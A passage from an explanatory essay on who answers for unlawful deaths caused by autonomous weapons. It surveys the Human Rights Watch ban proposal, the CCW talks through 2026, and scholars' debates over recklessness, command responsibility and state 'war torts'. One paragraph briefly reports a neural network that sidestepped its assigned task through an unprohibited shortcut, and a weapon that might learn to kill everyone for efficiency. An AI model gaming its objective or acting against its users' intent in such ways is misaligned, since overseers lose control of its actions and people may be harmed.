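Docherty and Weizmann describe much the same obstacles to accountability, from proving a guilty state of mind to suing in a foreign court. But Weizmann counts the state's duty of reparation as one of the routes to responsibility, while Docherty sees an accountability gap unless a person or company is held responsible.

Docherty also distrusts limits on how armies may use a weapon. Even generally responsible armies used cluster munitions widely in populated areas before the 2008 treaty banned them, although defenders often said an army could lawfully drop them on a lone military target in a desert. She expects armies to be similarly tempted to use autonomous weapons beyond such limited settings, and fears that repressive governments and armed groups would acquire them and override any safeguards.

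Human Rights Watch therefore recommended that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both by treaty and in national law. Weizmann would ban only the deployment of systems that fail her conditions of foreseeability and control. The two proposals are closer than they look, because a weapon under meaningful human control is not "fully autonomous", so an army could keep a weapon that its supervisor really was able to stop. Docherty would also ban making weapons without such control, so that nobody has to check each strike to see whether an army kept to the conditions.

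The accountability argument does not justify this ban by itself. It shows that some unlawful deaths would go unpunished, but this also happens in wars without autonomous weapons, and a government might accept it if the weapons killed fewer civilians overall. Docherty thinks this unlikely, but that is a prediction about how well machines can follow the law of war. She adds the accountability gap to that argument and to the moral argument for a ban.

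### What became of the proposal

Campaigners took the proposal to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that covers particular weapons in separate protocols. Human Rights Watch had some reason for hope, because the members had banned blinding lasers pre-emptively in 1995. But the members decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement.

The members agreed most easily on general principles, such as the 2019 principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. In its 2022 report, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, their expert group affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits with such weapons. That does not answer Docherty, who had already conceded that states would be responsible.

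Human Rights Watch returned to the accountability gap in its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, this time arguing that the gap threatens victims' right to a remedy. By then it wanted a treaty that would ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest.

The experts' working draft came closer to addressing Docherty's concern. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2026), which sets out the draft as of 18 December 2025, repeats that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It also requires states to "ensure individual accountability", including by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

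Under that second clause, individuals must answer as well as states. But the clause ties this duty to states' obligations under international humanitarian law and creates no new crime, so it would not help a prosecutor if nobody had the state of mind required for a war crime. The Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed parts of the text in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but insisted that accountability can be meaningful only if humans have meaningful control over the weapon.

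The drafters had deleted a clause that might have helped more. It required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for the clause to be restored. Commanders who can predict a weapon's effects have the knowledge that their criminal liability depends on. The clause also resembles Weizmann's condition of foreseeability.

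ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States argued existing law was enough. By August the ICRC (2026) was recommending additions so that the draft would do more than restate that law. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph on human control that called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". The experts adopted their final report in September. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the experts' progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

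The convention's Seventh Review Conference did not agree to negotiate a binding ban. Nearly 100 countries wanted such negotiations, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, describes the last night of drafting. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

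The nations at the UN talks gave themselves until 2028 for more talks but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The decision does not settle the instrument's content or legal force, so it does not make the draft clauses on responsibility binding.

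Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. States negotiated the treaty on cluster munitions that way, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined it. They might not join a treaty on autonomous weapons either. That treaty would then depend on the stigma that Docherty hoped a ban would create, even among states that refused to sign.

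## The critics: existing law suffices, or states should pay

Human Rights Watch argued in "Mind the Gap" that "neither criminal law nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability" for the people involved in using autonomous weapons. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, criticised the report in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He objected to the word "guarantees", conceding that no one can guarantee accountability. But he argued that the law has enough tools to secure it when appropriate, because autonomous weapons come under the same rules as other weapons. He considered autonomous weapons lawful and thought it better to develop norms for controlling them than to ban them.

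### Is an unpredictable launch already illegal?

Dunlap's response to the worry that such weapons act unforeseeably is also quoted in McDougall's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019). He argued that commanders and operators who field a weapon whose attacks they expect to be unforeseeable have already committed "a punishable breach" of their duties, and so has their state.

Tim McFarland, who studies the law of autonomous weapons, explained the reasoning. If nobody was in a position to take the precautions needed to keep the weapon to lawful targets, launching it was illegal. If somebody did take those precautions, that person exercised control over the weapon, so there is no gap. McFarland rejected the idea of a gap again in a book chapter, *Accountability* (2020).

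This places the wrong in the launch under existing law, as Weizmann wanted a new ban to do. But an illegal launch is not always a crime. A commander who never asks how the weapon performs in rain may break the rule on precautions, and his state may then owe reparation, but a war crimes court would need proof of his state of mind. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Rebecca Crootof cites in *War Torts* (2016), treats a failure to take precautions as negligence punishable "at least by disciplinary sanctions". So the army could lawfully demote or dismiss him, if it were willing to.

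McDougall, a former legal adviser to the Australian government, doubts that McFarland's two possibilities cover everything. Even if an army tests a weapon thoroughly, limits where it operates and satisfies every rule, the weapon might still do something nobody predicted. She doesn't think the law demands a weapon that never errs, provided its errors occur in the kinds of cases humans also find hard. Her example of unexpected behaviour is a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google used to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. It avoided the task by developing a method that nobody had prohibited. Michael Schmitt, the co-author of *Out of the Loop*, once dismissed weapons that "go rogue" as an invention of Hollywood. He later reported that an expert could not absolutely rule out a future weapon learning to kill everyone because that was more efficient.

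McFarland is right that precautions are a form of control. But a commander who took all of them has a good defence, so even with this kind of control there may be no one to convict.

Human Rights Watch answered objections of this kind in *Making the Case* (December 2016), which rebuts sixteen of its critics' contentions. Some critics had called accountability an "a priori principle" that was not worth the lives better weapons might save. Human Rights Watch responded with the legal duties and the deterrent effect it had cited in "Mind the Gap". It told critics who thought existing law sufficient that command responsibility deals with preventing crimes, "not an accident or design defect", and that commanders would not always know enough about the technology to anticipate a particular attack.

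Dunlap's argument suggests the reply that a commander who understands a weapon that poorly should not launch it. Human Rights Watch strengthens this reply by describing the weapons as able, by definition, to attack civilians unforeseeably, since any commander who accepts that description has been warned. The reply is much weaker for a weapon with a long record of reliability. As Crootof points out, if merely being able to act unpredictably were enough to put commanders on notice, they would always be on notice about their human soldiers too. The hardest cases for Dunlap and McFarland are therefore the rare failures of weapons that an army had good reason to trust.

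### Crootof's war torts

Crootof writes about those failures, using the example of a naval weapon that is ordered to attack enemy warships in a set area but sinks a cruise ship instead. She argues that such disasters are bound to happen eventually, because complex systems with tightly linked parts have accidents even in industries that take safety seriously, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. She thinks anyone who intended the sinking or was reckless about it should be prosecuted. Otherwise, she holds that no one can be convicted under existing law and that no one should be.

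Crootof also opposes extending war crimes to cover negligence. She argues that fatal carelessness is so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and "if everyone is a criminal, no one is". She agrees with Sparrow that it would be unjust to punish people for a machine's unpredictable actions. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such machines, but Crootof concludes that states should pay for the damage.

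Her model is tort law, the part of domestic law that lets injured people claim compensation for a wrong even if it is not a crime. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. She would make states strictly liable for war torts involving autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

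One reason for strict liability is that carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove with such a complicated machine. Another is that it gives armies a reason to launch fewer of the weapons. If states paid only for negligence, a state whose army tested its weapons properly would owe nothing, however many it launched. Under strict liability, every additional launch carries a risk of having to pay.

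A state already owes reparation for its breaches, usually without proof of intent, and Crootof says that her scheme largely clarifies existing law. But the scheme could change what counts as a breach. Under the ordinary rules, whether an attack is a breach often depends on what the attackers expected and which precautions were feasible, so the families in the bus example might have no claim if nobody foresaw the attack. Crootof would attribute the weapon's own actions to the state. Her examples suggest that she would also judge the violation by what the weapon did, in which case the families could recover, but she never quite says this. A war tort still requires a serious violation, and she leaves open whether states should pay for all unexpected harm to civilians. If a tribunal kept the usual tests for a breach, strict liability would do little to help those families.

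Crootof's proposal would more clearly change the procedure for bringing claims. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if the states involved have consented, and in 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its general jurisdiction. Crootof suggests a treaty with its own tribunal, where independent officials called "International Representative Plaintiffs" would sue states on behalf of victims. Victims could ask these officials to take a case instead of depending on their own government. The treaty might also require states to allow suits in their national courts, which could mean giving up immunity.

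Crootof thinks states might accept this because they object less to paying than to being blamed. The United States offered to compensate the families of the Iran Air Flight 655 victims soon after the disaster, but it never admitted fault, despite accusations of a "criminal act" and a "massacre". It also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007.

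### Does payment without blame count?

In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch repeated its objection to no-fault compensation and added that legal responsibility "recognizes victims as persons who have been wronged". Crootof's scheme would provide more of this recognition than a compensation fund, because the tribunal would publicly find that the state had broken the law. But it would not punish any individual, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks victims are owed retribution. Crootof could not easily add more blame, because she expects states to find the scheme attractive without it.

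Whether the payments would deter states depends on the amounts. The $32 million that the United States paid over several years of two wars is about half of what it agreed in 1996 to pay for Flight 655 alone. A rich state could treat payments of the smaller size as a minor expense. McFarland's chapter supports some caution about deterrence. In it, McFarland finds that autonomy would not greatly affect the law of state responsibility, but that this law is unlikely to restrain violations sufficiently. A tribunal that regularly awarded sums like the airliner settlement would give armies a stronger reason for restraint.

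### Is recklessness enough for a war crime?

The number of deaths that fall into the gap depends partly on whether a court can convict someone for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk. Recklessness differs from negligence, which includes failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.

In *Blaškić* (2000), trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the mental element of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions included intent and recklessness. The Red Cross commentary describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

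The Rome Statute is stricter. In *Katanga*, judges of the International Criminal Court held that the words "will occur in the ordinary course of events" in Article 30 require virtual certainty. McDougall concludes that recklessness is not enough to convict the direct perpetrator of the relevant war crimes. Crootof reads Article 30 as adopting the broader "wilful" standard, which usually includes recklessness, but McDougall's reading fits the words "will occur" better.

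The difference matters for the commander whose reports showed two mistakes in a thousand attacks. If he saw the danger to civilians and accepted it, judges applying the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard might convict him. The International Criminal Court would probably acquit him, because a 0.2% risk per attack is far below virtual certainty. A prosecutor might consider the attacks together, since 2,000 attacks at that rate would have a 98% chance of producing at least one mistake. But by that reasoning, a court would also convict any general who fought a long war knowing that some soldiers would eventually misidentify a target.

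McDougall doubts that even the broader standard would cover an operator who used a well-tested weapon as intended, because a reasonable person might have done the same.

### Is the weapon a tool or a subordinate?

Crootof finds that this choice makes no difference to direct responsibility. If the weapon is a tool, the user is guilty only of harm they intended or recklessly risked. If it is more like a soldier who disobeys, the user is guilty only of ordering or otherwise contributing to the crime. On either view, no one is guilty of an accident that nobody intended or foresaw.

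The choice matters more for command responsibility, because the Rome Statute can hold military commanders liable if they merely "should have known" of a subordinate's crime. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), an international lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, reports that nearly all scholars on both sides reject using the doctrine to hold careless commanders liable for a weapon's actions as if it were a subordinate. He regards the weapons as "highly sophisticated tools" and applies command responsibility only to the humans who program and operate them.

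Peter Margulies, another legal scholar, would extend the doctrine to cover the supervision of machines. Commanders would owe a duty of "dynamic diligence", including monitoring the weapon in real time, reviewing its decisions often, and limiting how long and how far it could operate. McDougall thinks this would add little, because a commander who did all this would not be liable if the weapon still went wrong, and one who badly neglected it could probably be prosecuted as a perpetrator without treating the machine as a soldier.

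Calling the weapon a tool leaves open the question of who used it. Docherty had warned that the operator and the programmer could each blame the other. Heller replies that an order to commit a crime would almost certainly leave a trace in the machine. He adds that a court can convict a commander without knowing which subordinate was guilty, because the Yugoslavia tribunal held in *Orić* (2006) that it is enough to show that the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control.

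Heller also thinks a conviction can be easier when many people are involved. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police. The officer who launched it didn't know about the fault, but the programmer did, so Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This is his weakest case because, as McDougall notes, a person can be guilty of aiding a crime only if someone else committed it, and the officer committed no crime.

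### The comparison with human soldiers

Heller mainly argues that a gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap human soldiers already leave. A soldier who destroys an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly careless. The same is true of a soldier who fires a rocket at an ammunition depot and kills dozens of civilians who arrived while the rocket was in flight. The soldier's commander cannot be liable in either case for failing to prevent a crime, because no crime occurred.

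Such mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the figure for Afghanistan at 50%. He doubts that training can do much about this. In one study, naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios, and the experienced officers showed the same biases as the novices. He claims only that machines may become better than soldiers at following the law of war, not that they already are.

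To illustrate Heller's comparison with invented numbers, suppose that soldiers in one campaign wrongfully kill 100 civilians, 70 by mistake and 30 on purpose. A court could in principle convict someone for the 30 deliberate killings. If autonomous weapons had instead killed 50 civilians, all by mistake, the gap would be smaller by his measure, because the number of deaths without a culprit would have fallen from 70 to 50, even though their share had risen from 70% to 100%. If the weapons had killed 80 by mistake, the gap would have grown, even though fewer civilians had died than with soldiers.

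Heller assumes most critics value accountability because it prevents deaths. For anyone who does, the totals matter more than the share. Sparrow instead opposed weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find anyone responsible, and his objection applies even if they cause few deaths.

Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, doubts that anyone can make the comparison properly. In her reply to Heller, *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, May 2025), she points out that there are no good statistics on soldiers' targeting errors and that a machine's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield.

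Her deeper objection is that armies increasingly use people and AI together, so their errors are hard to separate. She cites a report in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to mark people as targets in Gaza. According to one source in that report, staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If the target was a civilian, both the system and the person who approved the strike had made a mistake.

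The downing of Flight 655 supports Bo on this point. Heller presents it as a human error, in which the crew ignored data from the ship's Aegis combat system showing that the aircraft was climbing. Crootof writes that Aegis had mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter. If both are right, calling the disaster simply a human error or a machine error would be misleading.

Bo accepts that human mistakes already go unpunished, but does not treat this as inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly criminalise intended harm and partly to a lack of political will. When a strike kills civilians, each person who contributed to it can blame someone else's estimate or intelligence, and AI adds more people and steps. She wants lawyers to rethink criminal responsibility for the whole process, and expects prosecutions to focus more on failures to supervise a system and on the risks its users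 could foresee. She also warns against blaming whoever was nearest, as has happened to pilots after accidents involving automated aircraft.

Bo's reply gives reason to doubt Heller's prediction that machines will shrink the gap, but it does not show that they will widen it. It also does not support banning only autonomous weapons, because Lavender leaves the final decision to a person. A ban might not cover it unless lawmakers decided that 20 seconds was too short for meaningful human control.

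### If states can change the law, why ban the weapon?

McDougall agrees with Human Rights Watch that, under existing criminal law, no one would be responsible for some unlawful deaths, but she denies that this can justify a ban. She argues that if states decide someone must always answer for such deaths, they can amend the law "one way or another" to make someone criminally responsible. Whether to do so is a question of policy.

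McDougall also thinks the argument for a ban reverses the usual order, in which states normally prohibit a weapon under the law of war before making its use a crime. They added blinding lasers to the Rome Statute in 2017, more than twenty years after banning them. Nobody had previously argued for banning a weapon because its users would escape prosecution. If that were a good reason, she says, states would have to ban human soldiers, since they also kill civilians by mistake without anyone being guilty.

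A supporter of a ban can reply that McDougall's own survey shows how hard the gap is to close. Neha Jain proposes holding the commander who authorised the weapon responsible for grossly careless decisions, and Geoffrey Corn proposes the same for the officials who bought it. McDougall admits that under either proposal, no one would be responsible if everyone took proper care. Hin-Yan Liu would make it a crime to bring such weapons into war, just as it is a crime to recruit child soldiers. That would close the gap, but McDougall objects that it would effectively ban the weapons. States could instead punish a careful commander for an accident, but that is the scapegoating that Sparrow and Crootof both reject. So amending the law could apparently close the gap completely only by punishing blameless people or effectively banning the weapons.

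McDougall's point about order is easier to answer than the comparison with human soldiers, because states could ban the weapons first and make their use a crime afterwards. On the comparison, a supporter can reply that courts could at least try a soldier who murders civilians. But Heller and McDougall are right that, for honest mistakes, the law treats soldiers and the users of machines alike. The supporter then has to argue that machines would make more of those mistakes, or that it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill.

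McDougall concedes that states would find it exceedingly difficult to agree on new crimes, but she expects a ban to be no easier. A supporter of a ban might agree and still prefer to negotiate one, because a ban that states obeyed would prevent the weapon from being launched, while a new crime would mostly help after civilians had died.
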